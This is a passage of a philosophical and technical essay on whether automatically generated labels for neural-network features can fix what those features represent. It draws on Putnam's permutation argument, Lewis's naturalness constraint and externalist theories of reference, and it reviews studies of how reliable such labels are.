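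Harnad proposed that a basic set of symbols get their meaning from perception, through learned or innate capacities to tell kinds of things apart by their effects on the senses. Other symbols can then be defined in terms of these. A person who can recognise horses and stripes by sight, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra the first time they saw one. On Harnad's proposal, "zebra" still refers to whatever matches its description, but "horse" and "stripes" get their meaning from perception.

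Harnad's dictionary example and Devitt's argument support the same conclusion. Devitt asks which facts make a word refer, whether or not anyone knows them, while Harnad asks what a learner could get from the definitions. A learner might still work out what the words refer to, because a dictionary contains a great deal of structure. Perhaps only one assignment of things to words would make every definition true, and a patient enough learner could find it.

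### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam argued in the late 1970s that structure alone can never determine what terms refer to. Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, illustrates the argument with a cat, Nana, and a dog, Fido. "Nana is a cat" is true if "Nana" refers to Nana and "cat" to cats, but it is also true if "Nana" refers to Fido and "cat" to dogs.

An invented world with three objects, Nana, Fido and a cushion, shows how this works for a whole language. Nana is on the cushion, Fido is watching her, and the language treats "the cushion" as a name. A permutation of the objects maps Nana to Fido, Fido to the cushion, and the cushion to Nana. Every word's reference changes accordingly.

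| Expression | Usual reference | Permuted reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | Nana | Fido |
| "Fido" | Fido | the cushion |
| "the cushion" | the cushion | Nana |
| "cat" | Nana | Fido |
| "dog" | Fido | the cushion |
| "is on" | Nana and the cushion, in that order | Fido and Nana, in that order |
| "watches" | Fido and Nana, in that order | the cushion and Fido, in that order |

"Nana is on the cushion" is true on both interpretations. On the permuted one, "Nana" refers to Fido, "the cushion" refers to Nana, and "is on" applies to that pair. "Fido is on the cushion" is false on both. "Some dog watches a cat" is true on both, but on the permuted interpretation the cushion and Fido make it true. "Everything is a cat or a dog" is false on both, because the cushion is neither on the usual interpretation and Nana is neither on the permuted one.

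The same holds for every sentence of the language. Call the permutation π. If a name a referred to an object o, it now refers to π(o), and a predicate F now applies to π(o) exactly when it applied to o before. So the sentence "a is F" keeps its truth value. Relations work in the same way, with pairs instead of single objects. The truth value of a sentence built with "and", "or" or "not" depends only on the truth values of its parts, so it doesn't change either. Since π only rearranges the three objects, sentences with "every" and "some" also keep their truth values.

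Three objects have six permutations, counting the one that leaves everything in place, so the usual interpretation has five alternatives. With ten objects, it has 3,628,799. Adding definitions doesn't reduce the number. If "furry" is added to the language, each permutation applies to its reference too, so "Cats are furry" is true on every interpretation or on none. Harnad's learner could therefore find an assignment that makes the entire dictionary true and have no reason to think it was the right one.

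Devitt reports an example from Putnam that is meant to show that we cannot exclude the rivals by considering what would be true if the world were different. Putnam defines the words "cat\*" and "mat\*" so that, as things actually are, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are trees. Yet however the world had turned out, replacing "cat" and "mat" with these words in a sentence about a cat on a mat would not change whether the sentence was true.

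Putnam wanted a stronger conclusion as well. Imagine an ideal theory, one that passes every test scientists could ever set. If the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, some assignment of those things to its words will make it true. If words refer to whatever makes the theory true, the ideal theory cannot be false. Lewis calls this account of reference global descriptivism: it introduces the entire vocabulary at once, in the way that the detective introduced "Jack" and "Jill", with no older words to rely on. Since an ideal theory clearly could be false, he concludes that global descriptivism is not the whole truth about reference. (*A Note on Global Descriptivism and Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument* disputes that step, and holds that on the only reasonable reading global descriptivism doesn't make an ideal theory true automatically.)

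Global descriptivism extends the circular chain to every term in a theory. Putnam's argument confirms that this leaves too many candidate referents, because many assignments of referents make the whole theory true, just as many functions satisfy the rule for f without a starting value. The replies to Putnam try to add a constraint that singles out one assignment, as a starting value singles out one function.

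### Sensory primitives

One proposal, similar to Harnad's, is that experience fixes the reference of some words. Suppose that, in the small world, the look and feel of fur ties "furry" to Nana and Fido. Only two of the six permutations leave the reference of "furry" unchanged, the usual one and the one that swaps the two animals. If the sound of purring then ties "purring" to Nana alone, only the usual interpretation remains.

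Van der Gaast (2014), in *A Defense of Russellian Descriptivism*, develops a view of this kind using an example from Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green and the date is before 2050, or if it is blue and the date is later. We could interpret "green" as meaning grue and still keep "Emeralds are green" true forever if we also interpreted "emerald" as covering emeralds before 2050 and sapphires afterwards. Van der Gaast answers that an emerald on someone's desk will look the same when 2050 begins, but it will no longer be grue. If part of the meaning of "green" is that green things look a certain way, then "green" doesn't mean grue.

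A critic can reinterpret "looks the same" in the same way. Perhaps "colour" means shmolor, where blue things after 2050 have the same shmolor as green things before then. Van der Gaast replies that human senses respond to colour, not shmolor, and that people notice when their experience changes. The reply is good because it appeals to how people are built rather than to another sentence that the critic could reinterpret.

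The more serious limitation is that different things can look alike. Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment imagines a planet whose lakes hold a liquid that only looks like water. In 1750 nobody on Earth or Twin Earth could have told the two liquids apart, yet Putnam held that "water" already referred to a different liquid on each planet. If Putnam is right, sensory primitives alone cannot fix what "water" refers to. Van der Gaast accepts something close to this. He holds that a word's meaning depends only on what is inside the speaker, and that which liquid "water" refers to is a further fact that is not part of its meaning.

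### Causal relations and "just more theory"

Another proposal is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not dogs or cherries, stand in the right causal relation to people's use of the word. Other theories, which apply to thoughts as well as words, explain reference by what a state reliably indicates or by its biological function. Putnam replied that any such proposal is just more theory. To state the causal theory, we must add sentences containing the word "causes" to our total theory. A permutation can change the reference of "causes" along with everything else, and the enlarged theory will still be true on all the rival interpretations.

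Lewis answers that this objection misunderstands the proposal. A constraint on reference requires an interpretation to conform to it, not merely to make sentences about it true. Suppose someone in the small world adds the sentence "Nana causes people to say 'Nana'". The sentence is still true on the permuted interpretation, because "causes" now refers to some other relation, one that Fido has to people's saying "Nana". But if the constraint is causation itself, the permuted interpretation fails, because the cat, not the dog, led people to use the name.

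Devitt had made the same objection in 1983. Putnam accused his opponents of begging the question by assuming that "causation" refers to causation, and the philosopher Ernest Sosa called the dispute an impasse. Lewis explains that it looks like one because the sceptic can respond to any constraint a defender states by asking how the words of that statement got their reference. The defender either repeats the constraint, and seems to beg the question, or offers a new one, and faces the same demand. The rules of debate always allow the sceptic another reply, but the defender's statement may still be true, and its words may refer because of the constraint it describes.

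The distinction between satisfying a description of C and conforming to C seems sound, and it defeats the "just more theory" reply as a general objection. Lewis stresses that, as a consequence, speakers do not choose what fixes the reference of their words. If they established the constraint by deciding that their words should work that way, the decision would be one more thing they say or think, and Putnam could treat it as more theory.

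None of this settles which constraint is right. Devitt later came to think his causal reply was not entirely adequate. The word "cat" is causally connected to dogs as well as cats, so someone could define a rival causal relation, reference\*, that links "cat" to dogs. A defender of the causal reply then has to explain why reference matters and reference\* doesn't. Devitt answers that reference helps explain what people do. Suppose a woman sees a cat, Nana, thinks "I love that cat", and strokes Nana. That her thought is about cats helps explain why she does this, while its relation to dogs under reference\* explains nothing. He admits that the details of the causal relation have proved very hard to supply, since anything that causes us to say "cat" is also a feline and a mammal.

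### Causal descriptions

A description theorist can try to gain the causal theory's advantages by putting causation into the description. On this view, called causal descriptivism, speakers associate a name with a description like "the thing that stands in the right causal relation to my use of this name". Lewis prefers this view to a pure causal theory. He thinks it succeeds wherever the causal theory does, and that a cluster of causal and ordinary descriptions can handle cases where the two conflict.

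Causal descriptivism holds that a name refers to whatever fits a description of the causal relation between the name and its bearer. Raatikainen reports two objections from Devitt and Sterelny. The first is that the view requires every competent speaker to possess the correct theory of reference, which perhaps nobody does. The second is that the description is redundant, because if the causal relation holds between the name and the thing, that relation is enough to explain the reference.

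The redundancy objection is especially strong when the issue is the regress, because the description contains the words "causal", "relation" and "use", and what these refer to must be explained just as it had to be for "striped". Lewis recognizes this and advises causal theorists to keep a genuine causal constraint rather than replace it with a description of one. He prefers the descriptions, so he looks elsewhere for something to stop the regress.

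Some description theorists use an even simpler description, "the thing to which this name refers". Any speaker can use it, however ignorant, but it relies on reference, the relation that the theory is supposed to explain. Raatikainen points out that Jack, who knows no French, could associate every French word he meets with "whatever this word refers to" and, on this theory, could at once refer to things in French. Harnad's learner could do the same with every entry in the Chinese dictionary.

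### Natural properties

Lewis's own constraint, which he takes from G. H. Merrill, applies to the things referred to. Most ways of grouping things are arbitrary. The small minority that follow real similarities and differences in nature are called natural, and they are better candidates for reference. Naturalness comes in degrees. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, metal things than green things, and green things than grue things, but all of these are far more natural than the countless classes whose members have nothing in common. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that he measures a property's naturalness by the length of its shortest definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties, which are those at the most basic level. The correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances the naturalness of what its words refer to against the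 truth of what its speakers believe.

Lewis judges the naturalness of an interpretation as a whole. Dogs are as natural a class as cats, so the interpretation on which "cat" refers to dogs is less natural overall only because of the relations it assigns to words like "is on". On the permuted interpretation of the small world, "is on" applies to Fido and Nana, although Fido is not on top of Nana. In a world with millions of objects, it would apply to a huge number of pairs with nothing in common except that the permutation produced them.

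Unlike the causal theory, this constraint doesn't involve speakers' contact with things, so it works only if naturalness is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on anyone's theories. Van der Gaast explains why by supposing that "natural" only meant "mentioned by the best science of the future". No future science would come after an ideal theory, so the requirement would again be part of the theory, and Putnam could reinterpret it.

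Williams (2005) defends the proposal against the charge that it is ad hoc, but argues that it has severe limitations. Van der Gaast raises two objections. The first is that physics might have no most basic level. In that case there would be no perfectly natural properties, and on Lewis's view thoughts would have no determinate content. But we are much more certain that our thoughts have determinate content than that physics has a most basic level.

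His second objection is that natural properties of the required kind would make some errors impossible to correct. People once applied the word "gold" to iron pyrite, and chemists later corrected them. But if two basic properties, positive charge and "fool's positive charge", played exactly the same causal role, they would affect every instrument and observer in the same way. A physicist who called an instance of the second "positive charge" would be saying something false, and no discovery could reveal the mistake. Van der Gaast denies that such errors exist.

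Lewis has less reason to deny it. He rejected Putnam's conclusion because he thought a theory could pass every possible test and still be false. Anyone who believed such a theory would also be making a mistake that no inquiry could correct. The objection will therefore persuade mainly those who already doubt that truth can go so far beyond the evidence, which is the point on which Lewis and Putnam disagreed.

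## Whether the regress applies to automatic labels

Description theories face a regress because they explain the reference of one word by the reference of other words. Automatic labelling could face a similar regress because the label for a feature in one network comes from a second network. If the label gives the feature its content, something must also give content to the features of the network that generated the label.

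### The argument in four premises

The argument below is a reconstruction, modelled on Devitt and Sterelny's argument about "tiger".

1. A feature represents what its label says.
2. A label says what its words mean to the explainer that wrote it.
3. The explainer's words mean what they do because of what the explainer's own features represent.
4. The explainer's features represent what their labels say.

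If GPT-4 labels a neuron in GPT-2 XL "horses", premises 1 and 2 imply that the neuron represents whatever "horses" means to GPT-4. That depends on what GPT-4's features represent (premise 3), which depends on their labels (premise 4). Another explainer has to write those labels, and its features need labels too. The chain either goes on forever or returns to a network already in it. If content can't arise from an endless chain or a circle, no feature represents anything.

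Premise 4 is premise 1 applied to the explainer. It is listed separately because someone might think that labels give content to the features of the network under study, while the explainer's features get theirs in some other way.

### Labels as reports of content

Premise 1 has odd consequences if it means that a label gives a feature its content. OpenAI labelled GPT-2 XL's neurons years after training the network, so the neurons would have represented nothing until then. On Neuronpedia, a visitor who generated a new label for a feature could change what the feature represents without changing the network.

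Description theories are more plausible than this because a speaker who uses the word "tiger" has the description in mind, so it could at least help explain what she refers to. But GPT-2 XL had no access to the labels that GPT-4 later wrote for its neurons.

A philosopher could defend something close to premise 1 by holding that a system's states have whatever content the best interpretation gives them. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" suggests such a view. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the stance as treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, because this is the most effective way to predict and explain what it does. But which interpretation is best doesn't depend on whether anyone has written it down, and an actual label is only an attempt to state that interpretation, so it may be wrong.

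It is more natural to say that a label reports a feature's content. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, distinguish the interpretation we assign to a mathematical structure from the questions of content and grounding, whereas premise 1 conflates them. Their theory assigns properties to the positions in a network's vectors and describes how each transformation preserves, replaces or combines those properties. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why a state has one content rather than another, and a label doesn't explain it either.

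The labelling procedure doesn't determine which reports are correct, and a feature may have no single content to report. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, identifies a "monosemanticity assumption", roughly that every variable a model represents will have a single meaning in a good description of the model. Smith also warns that the notion of a single meaning is imprecise. Where the assumption fails, no short phrase will state the feature's content, however well the phrase predicts the activations.

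### Private and public meanings of a label

A label is written in English, and the explainer doesn't decide what English words mean. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes this point about human speakers. In British English, "boot" can mean the trunk of a car, but a speaker in Toronto can't use "There is something in the boot" to mean that something is in the trunk, because she has no reason to expect her Canadian listeners to understand her that way. Her intentions matter, but her audience's conventions limit what she can mean.

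Premise 2 does not account for this limit. Suppose the explainer and the scorer both happen to treat "horses" as covering cows at night. In the worked example with six texts, the scorer would then predict a 10 for the cow in the dark paddock, and the label "horses" would score 0.97 instead of 0.84. By premise 2, the label would describe the feature well, but people who read it would wrongly expect the feature not to activate on cows.

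Labels are written for people, so their public meaning is what matters. Rejecting premise 2 for this reason makes scores harder to interpret, since a high score might reflect an interpretation of the label that two models share but people don't.

### Reference through the language community

According to Premise 3, the explainer's meanings come from inside the explainer. Externalists about reference deny this. They think a word refers to something because of the history of its use in a community, which would explain how people who know almost nothing about Cicero can still refer to him.

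Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this view to language models. They imagine ants at a picnic whose trails happen to resemble the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness. Luke's only information about Peano is one false sentence he read, yet his word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano.

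Something similar holds for words for kinds of things. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but "elm" still refers to elms when they use it, partly because they defer to experts on trees. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a language model's training text have this sort of history too. If the model counts as a member of the speech community, its words refer to things even though it has no experience of them.

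Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also hold that an AI system's content depends on its external history and can't be found in its internal computations. But they think the standard externalist theories were modelled too closely on humans and need revision before they fit machines. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories may already be enough.

If either view is right, "horses" in GPT-4's label refers to horses because people used the word for horses in the texts from which GPT-4 learned it. The reference doesn't depend on what GPT-4's own features represent, so the regress ends without anyone having to label them.

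This answer has two limits. First, a label can refer to horses and still be wrong about the feature, just as Luke's message refers to Peano and is still false. Second, the answer leaves open what gives the feature its content, because a community gives the word "horses" its content by using it, but no community uses a direction in activation space to talk about anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the externalist answer because they think that words have meaning only through speakers' intentions and that language models have no intentions. In "A bat is stuck in the window", for example, the speaker's intention determines whether "bat" refers to an animal or sports equipment. If GPT-4 labels a feature "bats" and has no intentions, there is no fact about which kind of bat the label refers to. They argue that deferring to other people doesn't help, because borrowing a word's reference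 also requires an intention.

Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some intention may be necessary, but only an implicit intention to use words as one's community does. Young children seem to have this intention, although they couldn't describe it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have it.

An explainer is in a somewhat better position than Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples suggest. When they argue that a model's use of "tall" has no definite meaning, they set aside outputs that rely on a user's prompt for their meaning. An explainer's prompt is full of excerpts, many written by people. If the excerpts all describe cricket matches, their writers' intentions determine what "bat" means in them, and the label might inherit that meaning. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still ask what in the explainer connects its word to the writers' words.

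If they are right, premise 3 is false because the explainer's words mean nothing. This is hard to accept, although they make it less so by arguing that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from outputs that are strictly meaningless.

It is also uncertain whether a language model belongs to a speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen find it suggestive that chatbots converse in ordinary ways, which makes them look more like Luke than the ants. Freire and colleagues caution that people attributed understanding to ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot, and that a more fluent program may only strengthen the same illusion.

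Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that a model's text gets its meaning from the human text it draws on, much as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. This view doesn't require membership, but it has difficulty when a model introduces a new name for a new thing, because there is no earlier use to copy. Most labels avoid this problem because they combine familiar words, but it would arise if an explainer coined a term for a pattern with no English name.

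*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that even if models inherit reference from people, connecting a model's words to earlier human uses doesn't explain what made those uses refer. This is a fair objection to externalism as a full theory of reference. But stopping the regress of labels only requires that human words refer somehow, and that nobody had to label human brains first.

Søgaard (2025) raises a different problem in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* Training starts from random numbers that influence the resulting model. Two models trained on the same texts have the same textual history, so a purely external theory can't explain any difference in meaning that comes from their starting points. Søgaard isn't sure that externalists have to explain it. He prefers a mixed view, in which proper names get their reference mainly from a chain of speakers, while colour words depend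 more on how the model organises its concepts internally.

On that view, premise 3 is partly true. The meaning of "red" in a label would depend partly on the explainer's internal states, and the regress could continue through those states unless they have content without being labelled.

### Features with content of their own

Many philosophers would say that internal states can have content that nobody has described. Animals had representations long before anyone wrote about them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière apply theories developed for biological systems to neural networks, but allow that networks may need a different theory. They say any such theory should separate content from correlation, allow for error, identify which internal states carry content, and help predict the effects of intervening on those states, none of which involves a label.

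In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz argue that interpretability findings about networks' internal workings make it increasingly hard to maintain that language models merely imitate linguistic patterns. They add that the findings support this conclusion only when combined with a theory of what understanding is.

Rejecting premise 4 in this way makes premise 1 hard to keep. If GPT-4's features can represent horses without labels, it is unclear why GPT-2 XL's features should need them. A defender might reply that people trained GPT-4 with feedback on its answers, whereas GPT-2 XL only learned to predict text. Some philosophers think this kind of feedback is what connects a model's words to the world.

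Søgaard objects that this view could treat two identical models differently. If a model is already so good that training with feedback changes none of its parameters, the versions before and after training would be identical, yet only one would refer to anything. Externalists may accept this, since they already allow that a thing's history affects its content. But it is awkward for anyone who wants to use labels to distinguish networks whose features have content from networks whose features don't.

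### Accepting the circle

Someone could also accept all four premises but deny that a circle is a problem. Holists think that expressions get their meaning partly from one another, so they need not object to contents that depend on one another.

Grindrod finds holism in the way language models place words in a high-dimensional space, where words with similar meanings lie close together. A word's position has no significance by itself, since two models can use entirely different spaces. The two models capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both.

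If word meanings were combinations of SAE features, as in the "king" example, a word's neighbours wouldn't matter. Grindrod answers with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten columns, we could combine the same strips to rebuild many different words, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. Similarly, an SAE's success in rebuilding activations from its features doesn't make those features units of meaning.

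He also looks at the four features of a small model that are noticeably active for the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. One responds to forms of "grow" and reaches 45% of its maximum activation. The others respond to things like the ending "-ing" and reach between 8% and 15%. The first feature already supplies most of the word's meaning, so the four features hardly break "growing" into simpler parts.

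Training can also push features away from basic meanings. A larger SAE may replace separate features for "blue" and "square" with a single feature for blue squares, because then only one feature has to be active instead of two. For the same reason, a feature for women's names may exclude "Lily" if that name has its own feature.

Grindrod concludes that features belong beside words in the same network of similarities and aren't more basic than words. Holism therefore still holds, provided that the features can be counted. This condition is a problem because features are directions, and there is always another direction between any two, which suggests that there are infinitely many features. He replies that we shouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between one for salt and one for air conditioning. That is plausible, but it rests on an intuition about meaning, and the geometry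 of the space doesn't guarantee it.

Grindrod's conclusion only partly helps someone who wants to accept the circle of labels. He describes the picture of meaning that language models suggest, without claiming it is correct. His network also relates features to words and to other features by similarity, whereas the regress relates features to phrases that an outside explainer wrote. He thinks automatic labels point towards atomism, the view that each unit has its meaning independently of the others, because a list of labels is a "flat dictionary" with little indication of how the features are related.

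A holist could try to use those relations in place of labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that features A and B have a similarity of 0.8, B and C have 0.5, and A and C have 0.2. Suppose the words "horse" and "cow" also have a similarity of 0.8, "cow" and "milk" have 0.5, and "horse" and "milk" have 0.2. Only one of the six ways to pair the features with the words preserves all three numbers: A with "horse", B with "cow" and C with "milk". Søgaard reports that researchers have used this kind of resemblance on a large scale to match words across languages without a dictionary.

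This method doesn't need an explainer to write anything, but it matches features only with words. Søgaard calls this weak referential semantics, because it relates one representation to another rather than to the world. Putnam's permutation argument also applies. If "horse" referred to cows and "cow" to horses, the similarity numbers could stay the same.

### Dennett's reply to the homunculus regress

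The regress of labels resembles an older one about the mind. If someone explains vision by saying that an inner viewer, or homunculus, looks at a picture in the brain, they still have to explain how that viewer sees. Adding another viewer inside the first leaves the same problem.

Dennett replied in *Brainstorms* (1978) that inner interpreters, or homunculi, are harmless if each one is simpler than the system it helps to explain. A clever homunculus can be replaced by a team of less clever ones, and each of those by a team of even less clever ones, until the remaining jobs are so simple that a machine can do them without understanding anything.

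Automatic labelling usually goes in the opposite direction. GPT-4 is far more capable than GPT-2 XL, and a researcher who wanted labels for GPT-4's features would probably look for an explainer at least as capable. Dennett's way of eliminating the interpreter works in only a few cases. A short program to recognise Arabic characters could replace both the label and the scorer for the feature that responds to Arabic script, but no such program is available for the feature that responds to cows in a dark paddock.

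A homunculus is supposed to explain how a system works, whereas an explainer model plays no part in the system it describes. GPT-2 XL processes text in the same way whether or not GPT-4 labels its neurons. The explainer's greater complexity is a problem only if its labels give the neurons their content. If the labels report content the neurons already have, the explainer can be more complex than the model it describes, just as a biologist can be more complex than the worm she describes.

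### Self-labelling and human labellers

If a model labels its own features, the circle contains only that model. Given the four premises, what the horse feature represents depends on what "horses" means when the model uses it, and that depends on what the model's features represent, including the horse feature. Anthropic came close to this case when it used Claude to interpret features of Claude 3 Sonnet.

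Suppose a model labels one of its own features "horses", but the feature represents cows and the model's word "horses" also means cows. The label agrees with the feature just as well as if both were about horses, in the same way that x = x is true whatever x is. A model's agreement with itself therefore can't determine what its features or its words are about.

If labels are only reports, a model labelling its own features is no stranger than a person describing her own thoughts. But the model may repeat its own mistakes in the labels. If it can't distinguish horses from cows in the dark, it may also miss the difference when it processes the excerpts. Experiments on self-explanation can help measure this risk.

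The argument also applies to a human explainer if the same premises hold for people. The meaning of a person's words would depend on what her brain states represent, which would in turn depend on labels that nobody has written. Since people's words clearly mean something, the counterpart of premise 4 must be false for people. A human labeller therefore has an advantage over a model only if people have some source of meaning that models lack.

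Mandelkern and Linzen describe a case that casts doubt on perception as the source of a human labeller's advantage. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. He gradually learns to converse. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that Izzy has joined our speech community and can refer to Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this too, since Izzy is human and presumably has intentions. If this judgment about Izzy is right, a human labeller's advantage comes more from having intentions than from perception.

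People don't always write better labels, either. Bricken and colleagues published human and automatic labels for the features active on "growing". For one feature, the human label was "Words predicting me/myself/I ?". Grindrod finds the automatic label, which also mentioned the passage of time, more accurate. For another, the automatic label described physical actions involving force or effort. Grindrod found that the feature seemed to respond to verbs used with parts of the body, as in "his knees flexed", which is closer to the human label. He chose the example because it was unusually clear, so it can't show which kind of labeller is better in general.

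### The regress of trust

Even if GPT-4's word "horses" refers to horses, a researcher still has to decide whether to believe the label. Her confidence depends on GPT-4 having interpreted the excerpts correctly, and she hasn't inspected how it does this. If she tries to find out by examining labels for GPT-4's own features, she has to trust whatever explainer wrote those labels.

This second regress is about evidence, and it would arise even if every word and feature had a definite content. It is also easier to stop than the first. A chain can't supply content if nothing in it has any, but a researcher can have good reason to trust an explainer that she doesn't fully understand.

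A technician can decide whether to trust a thermometer by putting it in melting ice and then in boiling water, whose temperatures she knows independently. She doesn't have to know how the thermometer works or compare it with an endless series of other thermometers. Researchers can likewise test an explainer on features whose correct labels they already know, for instance because they built the network themselves.

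A hypothetical example shows why such independent checks matter. Suppose that 80% of an explainer's labels are correct, and that a scorer accepts 90% of the correct labels and 20% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 labels, it accepts 72 correct ones and 4 incorrect ones, so about 95% of the accepted labels are correct. If the scorer instead tends to make the same mistakes as the explainer, and accepts 90% of the incorrect labels too, it accepts 72 correct labels and 18 incorrect ones. Then 80% of the accepted labels are correct, the same as before scoring. A researcher can't tell which situation she is in by comparing the two models with each other, so she needs some features for which she already knows the right answer.

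Passing such a test may be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. Grzankowski (2024) makes this point in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, discussing tests based on human psychology that Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4. When a child passes a test of whether she understands that other people can have false beliefs, we can conclude that she does partly because we have good reason to think her brain works much like an adult's. We have no comparable knowledge about GPT-4, so it may have passed in some quite different way.

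Grzankowski's example of this danger is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early twentieth century. When asked for 7 × 2, Hans tapped his hoof fourteen times, but he was responding to small, unintentional cues from the people around him. He would have passed any test in which those people knew the answer, so testing him properly meant removing the cues. An explainer might similarly do well by guessing what the excerpts have in common without using the activations, so a good test has to include cases in which that guess would be wrong.

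Grzankowski recommends looking inside models as well as at their behaviour. Researchers can do this by changing an explainer's internal states and checking whether its answers change as they predicted, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on another explainer. If they only read more automatic labels, the regress of trust starts again.

Cappelen and Dever discuss what they call the "No-Content-Just-Evidence" view, on which the output of something like a stop-sign detector has no content and is useful only as evidence. This can work for a detector with one signal, because people can learn by repeated trials what the signal goes with. The view is harder to apply to an explainer's labels, because an explainer may write millions of different phrases, many of them for a single feature, and nobody can test each phrase separately. A researcher who trusts a new label because earlier ones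 were correct is assuming that its words have their ordinary English meanings.

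## Experiments on whether labels follow the feature or the labeller

A label depends on the feature, on the texts given to the explainer, and on what the explainer has already learned. Researchers can vary one of these and hold the others fixed. If a label follows the feature, it should predict activations on texts the explainer wasn't given, and learned features should get better labels than unlearned ones. If the label depends more on the texts or the explainer, it may look good even when the feature doesn't track the concept it names.

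### GPT-4's best labels on new sentences

An early test used the labels that OpenAI had published for GPT-2 XL. For *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, researchers drew 300 labels at random from those that scored at least 0.8. (They counted about 1,700 of these, whereas OpenAI's summary gave just over 1,000.)

They read each label as a claim that the neuron activates on every string that fits the label and on no others. To look for strings the neuron missed, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and write a sentence around each. To look for strings the label missed, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted. They then checked the sentences by hand and discarded wrong or ambiguous ones. Two fractions summarise the results:

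precision = fitting strings that activate the neuron / all fitting strings tested

recall = fitting strings that activate the neuron / all tested strings that activate it

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. On average, a neuron did not activate on about a third of the strings its label covered, and half of the strings that did activate it fell outside the label. The labels still carried some information. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons.

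OpenAI's correlation score missed these errors because it compared predictions with activations on ten excerpts, five with the highest activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if "2001" occurs in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label would therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

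Some of the errors show how a label can fit the excerpts and still miss the pattern. One neuron labelled "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and often failed to activate on days that didn't follow "on". Another had a label about small or minor changes, but its activations hardly changed when the researchers replaced "minor" with "major" and similar adjectives with their opposites. However, most of the activations that the labels didn't cover were on unrelated inputs that formed a coherent group of their own, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron. In those cases the label was incomplete, but the explainer may have correctly described the part of the pattern it covered.

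The researchers also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from the same prompt about the year 2000. If these neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons selected by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as neurons selected at random. Neurons selected because their activations correlated with the relevant words had a much larger effect, so selecting by label missed better candidates.

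The study covers one old model, and single neurons may be the wrong units to label. The labels are also vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and a label like "pizza and related food items" could include pizza ingredients, all Italian food, or both. Some of the measured error depends on how GPT-3.5 and the researchers interpreted such labels.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

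Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, kept the texts and the explainer the same and changed the network. They compared trained Pythia models, which are open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions whose weights were random. One version was the model before training. In two others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in one of these they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors a model first uses to represent each token.

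They trained SAEs on every version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and graded them by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. The reported score is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, in line with what Bricken and colleagues had found for a one-layer model. The gap between the trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model their scores overlapped.

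In a control experiment, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each token, such as "horse", a new random vector every time it occurred. The scores fell to about 0.5. High scores therefore require a stable relation between words and activations, but this relation can exist in an untrained network.

Features in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is low when a single token accounts for most of the activation. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks but not of the random ones, and some features in the trained networks responded to many different tokens and still had labels that scored well. The average labelling score does not reflect this difference between trained and random networks.

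In several published examples, the explainer added an idea to the label. In an untrained network, one feature's top three excerpts all contained the word "trainers". The label begins by describing nouns for people who train others, but only the first excerpt is about such people, while the second is about training simulators and the third is about shoes. In another random network, a feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and its label describes nouns for those who possess or have authority over something. The networks had learned nothing about coaching or authority, so these ideas must have come from the explainer and the texts.

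Heap and colleagues offer a reply on behalf of the method. Text has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are absent from most passages, and a random network may preserve it. Suppose the input x is a mixture of a few active elements z, so that x = Dz + noise, where the columns of the matrix D are the directions of the elements. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

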